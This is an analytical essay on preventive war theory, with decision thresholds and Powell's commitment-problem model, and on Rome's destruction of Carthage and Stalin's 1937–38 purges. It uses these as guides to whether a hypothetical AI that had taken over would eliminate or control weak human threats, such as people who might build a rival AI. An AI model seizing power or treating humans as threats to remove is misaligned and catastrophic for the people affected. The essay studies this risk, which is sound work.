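# Preventive war, the one percent doctrine and purges as guides to how a dominant AI would treat small threats

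## What prevention means and when it pays to act against an unlikely threat

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects an enemy to be more dangerous later, though no attack is under way. Historians have traced this reasoning through nearly three thousand years of decisions for war. People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence have recently taken an interest in that record because they want to know whether an AI that already dominated the world would bother with weak actors who might one day harm it. A dominant AI is a hypothetical system, or group of systems acting as one, that no other actor can overpower. Humans might live on under it with some weapons, computers and grievances, and it could destroy them, watch them or ignore them.

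The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI would have reason to act against humans. It asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?", and adds that humans left to themselves might build other AIs. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes a narrower argument. An AI that had taken over without gaining complete power might kill most people to improve its odds of keeping that power, because humans would still threaten it slightly. The notes roughly guess that the takeover and its aftermath would kill about a quarter of people, leaving aside worlds where the AI's industrial growth had already killed everyone. This is one person's guess on a speculative subject, and the motive behind it weakens as the AI's dominance becomes more complete.

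Nobody has observed a dominant AI, so the evidence has to come from comparable cases. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes, which are groups of past cases similar to the one being forecast. By some accounts, these are the best place to start a forecast, even for a technology without precedent. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) turned to the history of war. He relied on explanations based on relative power and incentives rather than the character of particular leaders, so they might also apply to agents that are not human. But he confined his argument to AIs of roughly human-level power. He thought the strategic models apply no more to systems vastly stronger than humanity than they do to people who step on ant-hills. The cases most worth studying are therefore those in which one side could have crushed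 the other and had to decide whether it was worth the trouble.

### Prevention and preemption

In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy (2011) defines prevention as a state's use of force to forestall an adverse shift in military power between itself and a rival. He sums up the logic as "better now than later". The state fears that decline will weaken its bargaining leverage, encourage the rival to demand more, and perhaps lead to a war on worse terms. The change in relative strength matters more than the particular quarrel between the two states.

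A preemptive attack is a first strike against an enemy the attacker believes is about to attack. The attacker does not want a war but thinks one is coming anyway, and hopes to gain by striking first. In a preventive war, the attacker wants to fight now to avoid a worse war later. Israel acted preventively when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, because it feared a bomb that Iraq might later build. Politicians and commentators often call both kinds of attack "preemptive", which lends preventive war some of the legitimacy of self-defence.

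Levy also warns against treating preventive war as a distinct type of war. He can think of no case in which the preventive motive alone was enough to cause a war. Germany in 1914 feared how strong the Russian army would be by 1917, but that war had many other causes. The question for any historical example is therefore how much the preventive motive contributed.

### The action threshold

If the danger is remote, how likely does it have to be before acting makes sense? Richard Posner, an American federal judge known for applying economics to law, gave an economist's answer. Posner (2004), in *Preventive War*, denied that an attack must be imminent before a state may rationally go to war, and proposed a comparison of costs and benefits to the nation. One can write the comparison with four quantities:

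- p, the probability that the threat materialises if nobody acts
- e, the share of the threat that action would remove
- L, the loss if the threat materialises
- C, the full cost of acting

An agent that does nothing expects to lose p × L. An agent that acts loses C for certain and still expects to lose a further p × (1 − e) × L, because action may not remove the whole threat. Acting is the better choice when p × e × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than the action threshold, C/(eL).

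Posner gave an example that the sociologist Kieran Healy quoted at length to make fun of it in *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* (Healy, 2004). A rival will attack with probability 0.5 and do damage of 100, so the expected loss is 50. Extra defences costing 15 would reduce the expected loss to 20, for a total of 35. A strike today costs 5 and ends the danger, so it is easily the best option. With these numbers, a strike is worthwhile whenever the probability of attack is above 5/(1 × 100), or 5 per cent, a tenth of the probability Posner assumed.

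Modest changes to the inputs move the threshold a long way:

| Cost of acting (C) | Share of threat removed (e) | Loss (L) | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 100 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 100 | 10% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 100 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.05% |

The second row covers an enemy who can rebuild. Levy notes that if the target can restore its capabilities within a few years, the benefit of a strike may not last long enough to justify the risk. In the third row, the quick strike has also turned into a long war. The fourth row matters most for a very powerful actor. A stronger state loses less by acting, which lowers its threshold, so a hegemon (a state so much stronger than those around it that none can match it alone) can act on suspicions that a weaker state would have to live with. But even a low threshold falls short of a zero-tolerance policy, under which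 a ruler acts against every suspected threat, however small or uncertain. This arithmetic would justify such a policy only if acting did no harm to the ruler or the threatened loss were unlimited.

The last row shows the other way to get a very low threshold, which is to fear something terrible enough. Two days after Posner's post, Healy (2004), in *Invading the Moon*, passed on a parody by a satirical blogger who calculated the probability of an attack from the moon at five in a billion. Since the moon men might end civilisation and obliterate the planet, the costs on the other side were staggering. The joke is arithmetically sound. With p at five in a billion and a fully effective strike, attacking the moon pays as soon as the feared loss exceeds 200 million times the cost of the expedition. Anyone free to choose L can justify anything, and evidence about p stops mattering. (A decision-maker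 who ignores p altogether and looks only at worst outcomes is following the rule called maximin, which bears on the one percent doctrine.)

C is harder to estimate than it looks, and most mistakes in using the formula probably come from getting it wrong. Acting has to be better than the best alternative, not just better than doing nothing. Suppose Posner's strike cost 30 instead of 5, and his defences always removed the same proportion of the expected loss. Doing nothing would then be best below a probability of 25 per cent, and building defences would be best between 25 and 37.5 per cent. The strike would be best only above 37.5 per cent, although the simple formula puts the threshold at 30.

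A state can also wait. A commenter under Healy's first post, dsquared, objected that war is irreversible, so whoever starts one gives up the chance to start it later on better terms. Investors call the worth of such a chance option value, and it can be large. Suppose a threat has a 10 per cent probability of being real and would cause a loss of 100, while striking now would cause a loss of 5. By the formula, striking is worthwhile, because the expected loss from the threat is 10. But suppose also that in a year the state will know for sure whether the threat is real, and that a strike will still work then, at a loss of 8. The state would then strike only if the threat was real, so the expected loss from waiting is 0.8, compared with a certain 5 from striking today. To justify striking at once, a state therefore needs some reason to think the opportunity is about to close, as well as a dangerous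 enemy.

Other actors also respond to the policy. Chris Bertram, another commenter on the post, relayed the philosopher David Rodin's argument that a state that adopts a doctrine of preventive war is planning attacks on others, so its own doctrine permits them to attack it first. The risk of such an attack is also part of C, though it matters less for a state that nobody can attack.

The decision also depends on how good the estimates are. Posner conceded that it is difficult to gauge the likelihood or size of a future attack, and he cited the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, but he did not consider this a compelling argument against preventive war. The economist John Quiggin took a dimmer view of the record. In *Consequentialism for beginners* (2004), he observed that when leaders considered striking first and held back, the danger often passed peacefully, and that when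 they planned a quick knockout, they often got a long, grinding war. If he is right, decision-makers tend to overestimate p and underestimate C, and both errors push them towards war. His observations don't establish how frequent these errors are, and nobody can test what would have happened if leaders had chosen differently. But the objection is strongest when the threshold for acting is low. If a leader puts a threat at 2 per cent when the true figure is 0.2 per cent, the error makes no difference with a threshold of 50 per cent but starts a war with a threshold of 1 per cent.

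The formula is right for a risk-neutral agent, one that values a gamble at its average outcome. A risk-averse agent prefers a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average, because each extra unit is worth less to it than the last. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from Forethought, which studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes an AI that would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, even though the gamble averages $50. It is not obvious whether risk aversion would push a worried ruler towards preventive war or away from it since, as Levy notes, both going to war and letting a rival grow are gambles.

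An agent's time horizon is how far ahead it counts gains and losses, and how heavily it discounts later ones. An agent with a shorter horizon gives less weight to a distant L. Levy suggests that elections may shorten the horizons of democratic leaders, who must answer for a war fought today but can leave the harm from delay to their successors.

### The commitment problem

Unlike a flood, an enemy can make a deal, and the threshold does not account for this. A deal can leave both sides better off because war destroys part of what they are fighting over. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning the whole prize and the fighting would destroy 20 per cent of it. Each can then expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the prize from war, so any division that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both. In a 1995 article, the political scientist James Fearon asked why states so often fail to reach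 such a bargain. One reason he gave is that they may hold private information about their own strength and have reasons to bluff about it. Another, which concerns prevention, is the commitment problem: both sides know that no court will enforce a rising power's promise not to use its future strength, so a declining power may prefer to fight now.

Robert Powell worked out when this leads to war. In the model that Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, took over from Fearon, two states divide a prize again and again, period after period. Fighting destroys a fraction d of its value for good, and the winner takes what is left. The rising state's chance of winning a war goes up by Δ after the first period and stays there. If both states are patient, war breaks out when

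Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is what the declining state loses by fighting later instead of now. The right side is what war destroys.

Suppose the rising state has a 30 per cent chance of winning today and a 65 per cent chance from the next period on, and war destroys 20 per cent of the prize. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the prize in every period. If it waits, the rising state will be able to get 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 by fighting and will accept nothing less, which leaves the declining state at most 0.48. So the declining state attacks. The condition is met because the increase in the rising state's chances, 0.35, times 0.8 is 0.28, which is more than the 0.2 that war destroys. If the rising state's chances had gone up only to 45 per cent, waiting would have left the declining state as much as 0.64, and it would not have attacked.

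Both states would have done better with a binding treaty that gave the declining one 0.6 of the prize permanently. But the rising state cannot make that promise believable, even though neither state is mistaken about the other or especially aggressive.

The less a power would lose by fighting, the smaller the shift that gives it reason to go to war. Rearranged, Powell's condition is that the shift in power, Δ, must exceed d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys 20 per cent of the prize, the shift must exceed 25 percentage points. If it destroys only 5 per cent, a little over 5 points is enough, and if it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough. The threshold formula also implies that a power with less to lose by fighting should react to smaller changes.

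Speed matters because the condition depends on the shift from one period to the next. If the same 35 points arrived in seven steps of five, the condition would fail at every step (0.05 × 0.8 is only 0.04). The declining state would keep most of its strength from each period to the next, and the rising state could always offer it enough to make waiting worthwhile. Patience also matters, because with the numbers above, a declining state that valued the next period at less than about 85 per cent of the present one could be bought off with a large enough payment today.

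Powell shows that sudden shifts in power also cause preemptive attacks. When striking first brings a big advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives that advantage to the other side, which shifts power suddenly. If war would destroy 20 per cent of what the states are fighting over, talks between patient states break down once a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it attacks first than if the other side does.

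The main obstacle to testing the theory of preventive war is that it concerns what leaders expect, while the data record only the power that states actually had. The statistical study *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) therefore used a model to estimate each state's future chances of winning a war. It found that when a state's chances were set to rise, another state was more likely to start a war against it. This is the direction the theory predicts, but it doesn't show that war is the normal response to a rising rival. Levy lists prominent exceptions: Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them getting nuclear weapons. He expects the motive for preventive war to be strongest when the shift in power looks permanent, when the rival seems likely to exploit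 it, or when it takes the rival past a military threshold such as a first nuclear weapon. The motive is weaker when the declining state can find allies or rearm instead.

### Enemies who will stay weak

This explains wars against rivals who will grow stronger. If Δ is zero, Powell's condition becomes 0 > d, which is never true, so the commitment problem by itself gives no reason to attack an enemy who is weak now and will stay weak. Such an enemy still isn't safe, because peace saves only d, and d is very small when one side can win with almost no losses. Goldstein set this case aside with his remark about ant-hills, and explaining such attacks requires something other than the commitment problem.

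One possible reason to act is the expense of keeping guard. Powell describes a second route to war that does not require a rising rival. Deterring an enemy costs money every year, and a state may prefer to fight one war that removes the need. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In Powell's model, if the two sides together spend 12 per cent of their combined resources on arms and a war would destroy 10 per cent, at least one of them prefers to fight. But a weak enemy takes few resources to destroy and usually few to guard against, so superior strength does not determine whether attacking is worthwhile.

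A weak enemy may also not stay weak. If a dominant AI fears that surviving humans might build a second AI, it fears a large and sudden shift in power, even if the humans themselves never get any stronger, and Powell's condition then applies in full. On the face of it, that fear gives the AI a reason to destroy or control the means of building a second AI, as Israel did with the reactor. It would take a further argument to show that the AI also has a reason to destroy the people.

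The remaining explanation is politics within the attacking state. Powell models a ruling faction that is more likely to keep power if it fights and wins than if it settles. Such a faction may choose a war that leaves the country as a whole worse off than a settlement would. It is more tempted to fight when victory is more likely, the fighting would be less damaging and holding office is more valuable. Weak enemies are therefore attractive targets. In this model, a state with a single set of interests would not fight the war.

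## Rome and the destruction of Carthage, 149–146 BC

In 149 BC Rome, by then the dominant power in the Mediterranean, declared war on Carthage, a trading city on the coast of what is now Tunisia. Rome had beaten Carthage half a century earlier, and Carthage had just lost its main army. The Carthaginians surrendered before any fighting and handed over their weapons. Rome then ordered them to leave so that it could demolish the city. They refused, and Rome took the city after a three-year siege and destroyed it.

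Most of the evidence comes from two Greek writers, Polybius and Appian. Polybius partly witnessed the events he described in *The Histories*. He had been tutor to Scipio Aemilianus, the Roman who took the city, and stood beside him as it burned. Only parts of his account survive. Appian's *The Punic Wars*, written about three centuries later, probably drew on Polybius, so figures that match in both may come from a single source. Appian's long speeches are a better guide to the arguments ancient readers found plausible than to what anyone said.

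### The peace of 201 BC

Rome and Carthage had already fought two long wars. In the second, the Carthaginian general Hannibal spent sixteen years in Italy and, by Appian's count, destroyed 400 towns and killed 300,000 men in battle. Scipio Africanus finally beat him in Africa, and in 201 BC Carthage accepted terms that were meant to keep it weak:

- It gave up all its war elephants and all but ten of its warships.
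- It would pay Rome an indemnity every year for fifty years. Appian puts this at 250 talents of silver a year, while the nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen puts it at 200.
- It could not fight outside Africa at all, and could not fight beyond its own borders in Africa without Roman consent.

Some senators had wanted to destroy Carthage. In Appian's version of the debate, a senator who favours peace argues that it makes no sense to despise the Carthaginians as powerless and also fear them. He says it would be easier to watch them than to destroy them, since they would fight desperately if cornered and their angry neighbours would help to keep them down. He adds that conquest would not be profitable, because the cost of garrisons would use up the rent from the land. Publius Cornelius, a relative of one of the consuls, replies that the best time to crush the Carthaginians is now, while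 they are weak and before they grow again. The majority voted for peace.

The Romans expected Carthage to be easier to guard than to destroy. For decades they were right, mainly because Masinissa, the king of neighbouring Numidia and an ally of Rome, did much of the guarding. He kept seizing Carthaginian land, and Carthage could not lawfully fight back without Roman permission. When it appealed to Rome, the Senate sent arbitrators. Appian writes that the Senate told them to favour Masinissa as much as they could. Even so, Carthage grew rich on farming and trade.

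### Cato and Nasica

In about 152 BC one of these Roman missions included Marcus Porcius Cato, an elderly former consul who had served in the war against Hannibal. The envoys saw well-farmed country and a crowded, wealthy city, and came home alarmed. Cato told the Senate that Rome's liberty would never be secure until Carthage was gone. In Plutarch's *Life of Cato the Elder*, he drops an African fig on the Senate floor and remarks that the country where it grew is only three days' sail away. One modern scholar thinks the fig came from Cato's own estate near Rome. Ancient writers report the sentiment behind the famous slogan *Carthago delenda est* ("Carthage must be destroyed"), but the familiar Latin wording dates only from around 1800, according to the classicist Vogel-Weidemann's paper of the same name (1989).

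In a surviving fragment of one of his speeches, Cato said that whoever prepares everything so that he can make war at a time of his choosing is already an enemy, even if he has not yet used his weapons. He treated the ability to attack as if it were an attack, which erased the difference between a preventive war and a preemptive one. This also made the accusation very hard to answer, because Carthage could offer evidence about its intentions, but Cato was judging it by what it was able to do.

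The timing helped him. Carthage's fifty years of payments ended by 151 BC at the latest, and so did its duty to provide hostages, which had given Rome some hold over the city's politics. A faction hostile to Numidia, and presumably to Rome, was also gaining ground in Carthage.

Scipio Nasica, who had twice been consul, argued against Cato. In Plutarch's account, he thought success had made the Roman people insolent and wanted the fear of Carthage to restrain them. Carthage suited this purpose because it was too weak to conquer Rome but too strong to despise. His argument is unusual because it treats a small threat as useful. If Nasica was right, destroying Carthage would have harmed Rome even if the Romans had lost nothing in the war.

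Nasica may never have said this. Several historians think that later writers, who dated Rome's moral decline from the fall of Carthage, attributed the argument to him, though others still believe it was his main reason for opposing the war. In a summary of the Roman historian Livy's lost account, Nasica says only that there was no just cause for war yet and that the Senate should do nothing rash. On that version, he and Cato might have disagreed about little more than the pretext. But Polybius says that the Senate had long since decided on war and was looking for a pretext that would satisfy foreign opinion, and that disagreement over this very nearly made the Romans give up the war.

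### Surrender by stages

Carthage soon gave Rome its excuse for war. Its popular faction expelled about forty of Masinissa's supporters, and he besieged a town in response. In the winter of 151–150 BC (the date is uncertain), Carthage broke the treaty by sending an army against him without asking Rome. Roman envoys arrived during the campaign. Appian says they had been told to stop the fighting if Masinissa was losing and to encourage him if he was winning. Masinissa trapped the Carthaginians on a hill and starved them into surrender, and his son's cavalry then killed many of them as they left unarmed. According to Appian, only a few of the 58,000 men got home. Carthage had lost the army that might have made its breach of the treaty dangerous to Rome.

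Rome began to raise troops. The Carthaginians condemned their commanders to death and asked how they could make amends. The Senate told them to satisfy the Roman people and, when asked how, replied that the Carthaginians knew perfectly well. Utica, a port about 11 kilometres from Carthage, then went over to Rome, which gave the Romans somewhere to land. In 149 BC the Senate declared war and, Appian writes, secretly ordered the two consuls not to stop until they had razed the city. He puts their force at 80,000 infantry and 4,000 cavalry. Modern estimates of the infantry are about half that.

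Rome had already declared war when the Carthaginian envoys arrived, and they surrendered unconditionally. The Senate promised that Carthage would keep its freedom, laws and territory if it sent 300 children of leading families as hostages within thirty days and obeyed the consuls' further orders. Polybius notes that people in Carthage were alarmed because the reply did not mention the city itself. A speaker named Mago told them they should have asked about that before surrendering, and they sent the hostages.

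The consuls, now camped at Utica, demanded all the weapons in Carthage. Polybius and Appian both say the Carthaginians gave up arms for 200,000 men and 2,000 catapults. The consul Censorinus finally ordered the Carthaginians to leave their city, which Rome would demolish, and settle anywhere in their own territory that was at least ten Roman miles (about 15 kilometres) from the sea. He added that Rome regarded the people, not the ground, as Carthage, and that Rome itself was twelve miles inland.

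In Appian's account, an envoy called Banno asked what the Romans could fear from a city whose ships, weapons and elephants they already held. He said nobody had ever destroyed a city that had surrendered before the fight and given up its arms and children. Rome offered to let the people live and said it wanted to remove only Carthage's means of becoming a naval power again. Banno explained that this offer was worth little because a great many Carthaginians earned their living from the sea and depended on the harbour Rome feared.

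When the news reached the city, crowds killed senators who had advised giving up the hostages and the weapons. The government freed the slaves, begged the general it had condemned to death to return, and turned the temples into workshops. Appian says the workshops made 100 shields, 300 swords and 1,000 catapult missiles a day, and that women cut off their hair to make the catapult strings. The consuls did not hurry, because they thought they could take an unarmed city whenever they liked.

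They were badly wrong. Roman attacks kept failing through 149 and 148 BC, and the siege turned in Rome's favor only after Scipio Aemilianus became consul for 147. That winter he destroyed the army that was supplying Carthage from the countryside. Appian claims 70,000 people died there, including civilians, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier figure of 30,000 men for that army. In the spring of 146 BC the Romans fought house by house for six days to reach the citadel. About 50,000 people came out after being promised their lives, and the Romans enslaved them. The Senate ordered Scipio to destroy whatever was left and forbade anyone to live there, though Vogel-Weidemann considers the traditional picture of total and permanent desolation rather exaggerated.

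### Fear, greed, glory or Numidia

Polybius and Appian both give fear as Rome's reason, and archaeology partly supports this. Excavations show that Carthage was at its richest between 200 and 146 BC and fully developed its harbour only in those years. They have also uncovered the remains of shipsheds and much naval material. Vogel-Weidemann argues that a navy would have been little use against Masinissa, so if Carthage was preparing for war, it was preparing to fight Rome. She concludes that the fear of a Carthaginian recovery was well founded, at least from the Roman point of view, but that Rome also acted from a colder policy of ruling by intimidation, which it had followed since defeating Macedon in 168 BC.

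That seems right about the long run, but it doesn't explain the war's timing very well. Having shipsheds did not give Carthage a fleet, and in 149 BC the city was probably weaker than at any time since 201. Rome could have waited and watched with little risk. But it might have lost its excuse for war, because Carthage had broken the treaty once and might have been careful never to do so again.

The historian William Harris thinks that fear had little to do with the war and that it was an extreme case of Roman hunger for power. He sees no strong reason to think the senators deceived themselves into believing the war was defensive, and supposes that they made a cold-blooded decision and then waited for a technical justification. Mommsen had earlier blamed commercial greed. The historians Frank Adcock and Ernst Badian objected that no ancient source says so and that Rome did not try to colonise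 the site or take over its trade. The Senate gave the city's land to Utica.

Individual Romans had something to gain from the war. Appian describes a rush of volunteers for an expedition that everyone expected to succeed. In 147 BC one of Masinissa's sons advised Scipio to finish quickly, because elections were close and a new consul might arrive to take the credit. Scipio then offered the Carthaginian general safety for himself, his family and ten other families. This looks like Powell's model, where the people who decide on a war collect rewards that the state as a whole does not. But most of it shows how men behaved after the war had begun, so it is weaker evidence of why the Senate voted for it.

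In 1913 Ulrich Kahrstedt proposed that Rome feared Numidia and destroyed Carthage to keep the Numidian king, Masinissa, from absorbing it and gaining a great port and capital. Badian called the theory absurd. Masinissa had been loyal for half a century, his kingdom was far from stable, and none of the many Greek opinions about the war in Polybius hints at such a motive. A weaker version is more plausible. Masinissa was nearly ninety and had several sons, so the Romans could expect trouble over the succession at a time when Spain and Macedonia were also restless. They may have wanted one fewer place where a war could start, though no source directly records this motive.

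If Harris is right that fear was only a pretext, then Carthage shows that weakness can attract an attack by making it look easy, and that a weak state cannot save itself by becoming less dangerous when danger was never the reason. It would not be evidence that hegemons overreact to small threats. The secret orders fit this reading, because the Senate had decided to raze the city before it knew whether Carthage would disarm. But they also fit a genuine fear of recovery. A senator worried about what a rich port might do in twenty years had no reason to be reassured when Carthage handed over its weapons, because it could make more, and the Carthaginians did go on to make 300 swords a day. The orders are much harder to reconcile with any fear that Carthage was about to attack.

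### What other states could learn

On either reading, compliance did not save Carthage. Each concession made Rome's next demand easier to enforce, and once Carthage had given up its weapons, nothing held Rome to its promises. This is a case of the commitment problem in which the stronger side cannot bind itself. Carthage could still fight after disarming, so disarmament gave neither side what it wanted.

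Polybius recorded how Greeks at the time argued about Rome's treatment of Carthage. Some admired Rome for removing a permanent menace. Others thought the Romans were acquiring the same lust for domination that had ruined Athens and Sparta, since Carthage had done them no immediate wrong and had agreed to obey every order. A third group accused Rome of fraud for revealing its demands one at a time. Rome's defenders answered that a people who surrender unconditionally have authorised whatever follows. For a weak state, this defence was at least as alarming as the criticism, because it implied that the only safe time to bargain was before surrendering, as Mago had said. Weak states could also see that Rome gave Carthage's land to Utica, which had changed sides early, and destroyed the towns that had stood by Carthage. Polybius does not say what any government did differently as a result.

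In the same decades, Rome spared several weak states that had annoyed or opposed it. During Rome's war with King Perseus of Macedon, many citizens of Rhodes had spoken openly in favour of helping him, and after his defeat some Romans wanted to attack the island. Cato spoke against it. As quoted by Gellius in *Noctes Atticae* (translated 1927), he asked whether anyone thought it fair to suffer for merely having wished to do wrong. The Senate stripped Rhodes of its mainland possessions and renewed the alliance a few years later. Rhodes had never marched on Rome, which may be why Cato could forgive its hostile wishes but would not let Carthage keep its harbour. Numidia remained a kingdom, and when Masinissa died in 148 BC he left it to Scipio Aemilianus to divide power among his heirs. Even in Macedonia, Rome abolished the monarchy in 168 BC but did not annex the country until a pretender to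 the throne had led a revolt.

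## Stalin's mass purges of 1937 and 1938

The Soviet police shot roughly 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938, many of them because they had once owned a prosperous farm, had belonged to a rival party or came from a Polish family. This was not a preventive war, because the victims lived under the government that killed them, but Stalin's colleagues later defended the killings with the same reasoning. They said that war had been coming and that these people might have helped the enemy.

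The best-known victims were Communist leaders who confessed to absurd plots at show trials in Moscow, but they were a small minority. Party members, not counting those already expelled, made up 7 per cent of the victims in 1937 and 10 per cent in 1938, according to *Stalin's Loyal Executioner*, a biography of the police chief Nikolai Yezhov (Jansen and Petrov, 2002). Most of the others were ordinary people whose names were already in police files.

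### Order 00447

The killing began after the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, adopted a decision of Stalin's on 2 July 1937. The decision blamed sabotage and crime on people who had come home from exile and prison camps, many of them former kulaks, peasants whom the state had classed as rich and driven off their land in the early 1930s. Regional party and police chiefs had five days to report how many people they would shoot and how many they would send away. Nikita Khrushchev, who then ran the party in Moscow, reported 41,305 people in his province, including 8,500 for execution.

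Yezhov, who headed the secret police (the NKVD), called regional chiefs to Moscow on 16 July. One of them later testified that they had tried to outdo each other with their numbers, and that Yezhov had told them some innocent people would inevitably die. That chief was under arrest when he testified, so his account needs some caution. But according to two other sources, Yezhov told the meeting that if "an extra thousand people will be shot, that is not such a big deal".

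Yezhov presented Order 00447 on 30 July and the Politburo approved it the next day. The economist Paul Gregory translates much of it in a chapter on the purge (Gregory, in *The Great Terror*). It listed nine groups of targets, which between them covered:

- former kulaks who had escaped or served their sentences
- former tsarist officials and veterans of the White armies, which had fought the Bolsheviks in the civil war
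- members of other political parties
- active clergy and members of religious sects
- habitual criminals, including some already in camps

Officially, most of these people also had to be doing something against the state. Gregory points out that in practice they were treated as enemies because of who they were, and a former priest or White officer could not change that by supporting the government.

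The police would shoot people in the first category, the "most hostile", and send those in the second to camps or prisons for eight to ten years. Each region had a quota for each category, and the camps had a quota of 10,000 executions. The operation would start on 5 August and take four months.

In each district a group of policemen made the arrests, interrogated the prisoners, recommended the sentences and carried them out. The only check on them was a tribunal of three, the troika, which usually consisted of the regional police chief, the party secretary and a prosecutor. The troika did not see the prisoners, and nobody could appeal its decisions. A police official in the Siberian town of Tyumen recalled presenting 50 or 60 cases an hour. In Leningrad the troika condemned 658 people to death in a single day.

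### How the quotas grew

Officials called the quotas "limits", but Yezhov invited the regions to ask for more. In October he told the new police chief in Smolensk that it was "better too far than not far enough". Omsk province started with a quota of 1,000 executions. Stalin agreed to 8,000, and by December the troika there had condemned 11,050 people to death. The national totals, which Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2007), in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, took from work in the Soviet archives, show the same growth:

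| | Execution | Camp or prison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order, July 1937 | 75,950 | 193,000 | 268,950 |
| Increases approved by the Politburo | 150,500 | 33,250 | 183,750 |
| Increases approved by the NKVD alone | 129,655 | 170,960 | 300,615 |
| All approved sentences | 356,105 | 397,210 | 753,315 |
| Actual sentences | 386,798 | 380,599 | 767,397 |

The troikas condemned five times as many people to death as the original order had planned, and about 30,000 more than anyone in Moscow is known to have approved. The NKVD approved some of the increases without the Politburo. It is not clear on whose authority it did so, but Jansen and Petrov think Stalin probably agreed to them in notes on the requests or in conversation with Yezhov.

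Regional officials had good reason to ask for bigger quotas. Anyone who asked for too little risked looking soft on enemies, and Yezhov replaced the police chief of Ukraine with a more fanatical man even though the first chief had arrested 160,000 people. Interrogations also kept producing new names, because the order told the police to uncover all of a prisoner's criminal ties, which they did mostly by torture. In one case in Novosibirsk, a prisoner named five accomplices. If each new suspect had also named five more, the fifth round alone would have produced more than 3,000 suspects. A police office that did not ask for a bigger quota for these suspects could itself be accused of conspiracy.

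### The national operations and the halt

A second set of orders targeted people with links to hostile neighbouring states. Yezhov ordered the arrest of German citizens in the defence industry on 25 July 1937 and started the operation against Poles on 11 August. Similar operations followed against Latvians, Finns, Greeks, Romanians and several other groups. One order covered nearly 25,000 people who had come back from Harbin in China, where most had worked on a Soviet-run railway. Yezhov claimed that the great majority of them were Japanese agents.

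These operations had no quotas, so regional police chiefs could arrest as many people as they liked. The order translated in *The "Polish Operation" of the NKVD* required them to arrest at once every spy or saboteur whom a prisoner named. The police chief and prosecutor of each region proposed the sentences and sent them to Moscow in albums with a short summary of each case. Officials there sometimes went through 600 to 2,000 cases in an evening. They still could not keep up, and in September 1938 the Politburo handed the remaining cases to special troikas in the regions.

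In the national operations, 74 per cent of those sentenced received the death penalty (247,157 of about 335,500 people), compared with 50 per cent under Order 00447. The Polish operation alone accounted for more than 111,000 death sentences. Stalin wrote "Very good!" on a report about it in September 1937. The government also deported more than 170,000 Koreans from the Far East to Central Asia in case they helped Japan.

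A single decree on 17 November 1938 ended the mass operations, abolished the troikas and banned mass arrests. Stalin blamed the excesses on Yezhov, whom the police later arrested and shot. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk's revised totals for October 1936 to November 1938 are 1.7 million arrests and 740,000 death sentences (Khlevniuk (2015), in *Top Down vs. Bottom-up*). One decree stopped killing on this scale, which is strong evidence that Stalin could have stopped it earlier.

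### A fifth column before a war

Khlevniuk argues that Stalin ordered the purges to destroy a possible "fifth column", meaning people who would help an invader from inside the country. The phrase came from the Spanish Civil War, which began in July 1936 and which Stalin followed closely. Germany and Japan signed a pact against international communism that November. In June 1937 Stalin told his military council that plotters in the army wanted to make "a second Spain" of the Soviet Union. Japan attacked China on 7 July, while the regions were still drawing up their lists. Hiroaki Kuromiya, another historian of the period, also reads the terror as preparation for war.

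On this reading, the international crisis made domestic enemies seem more dangerous even if they had not grown stronger or more numerous. A resentful former kulak who could do little in peacetime might do more with a German army nearby, and by then it could be too late to look for him. This is the "better now than later" logic of preventive war, except that Stalin worried about his enemies gaining an ally rather than about their own growth.

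The historian J. Arch Getty objects that Order 00447 does not mention a foreign threat. Khlevniuk answers that the orders for the national operations mention one repeatedly. Both are right about the documents, so fear of war probably explains the national operations better than it explains Order 00447. Concern about the elections due on 12 December 1937 fits that order well. A new constitution had given the vote back to former kulaks, priests and White officers, and the operation was given four months, which would have ended a week before the elections. In 1939 Stalin gave the repressions some of the credit for how smoothly the elections had gone. This motive was also preventive, but the threat was domestic and would have come much sooner than a war.

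The leaders of the purges don't seem to have believed that all the victims were guilty. In a 1937 speech Stalin told citizens to report anything suspicious, even if they were right only 5 per cent of the time. The historian Jörg Baberowski attributes a harsher version to him, in which killing people is worthwhile even if only 5 per cent of them are enemies. If Stalin meant it, his action threshold was a 5 per cent chance or less that a person was an enemy. Looking back on 1937 decades later, his deputy Vyacheslav Molotov put the error rate much lower. He thought one or two in ten of the victims had been innocent, and he did not mind: "so what if one or two extra heads were chopped off".

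### Why a ruler might knowingly kill innocent people

Gregory and colleagues built a model to show how a ruler who cared only about keeping power could reach the same conclusion. In the model, he is overthrown if enemies make up too large a share of the population. He could try to win people over, but the Bolsheviks were unwilling to change their main policies, and they had won only a quarter of the vote in the election of 1917. The alternative is to kill or imprison enemies until their share is small enough, but enemies hide and the police make mistakes.

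Three quantities determine how many people he removes:

- α, the share of the population who are enemies
- θ, the largest share of enemies the ruler can survive
- ρ, the probability that the police classify a given person correctly

The police label some enemies correctly and some innocent people wrongly. Among everyone they label as an enemy, the share who really are enemies is

q = ρα / [ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α)].

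If the ruler removes a fraction m of the population, all of them people with the label, then enemies make up (α − qm)/(1 − m) of those who remain. He needs this to come down to θ, so he must remove

m = (α − θ)/(q − θ).

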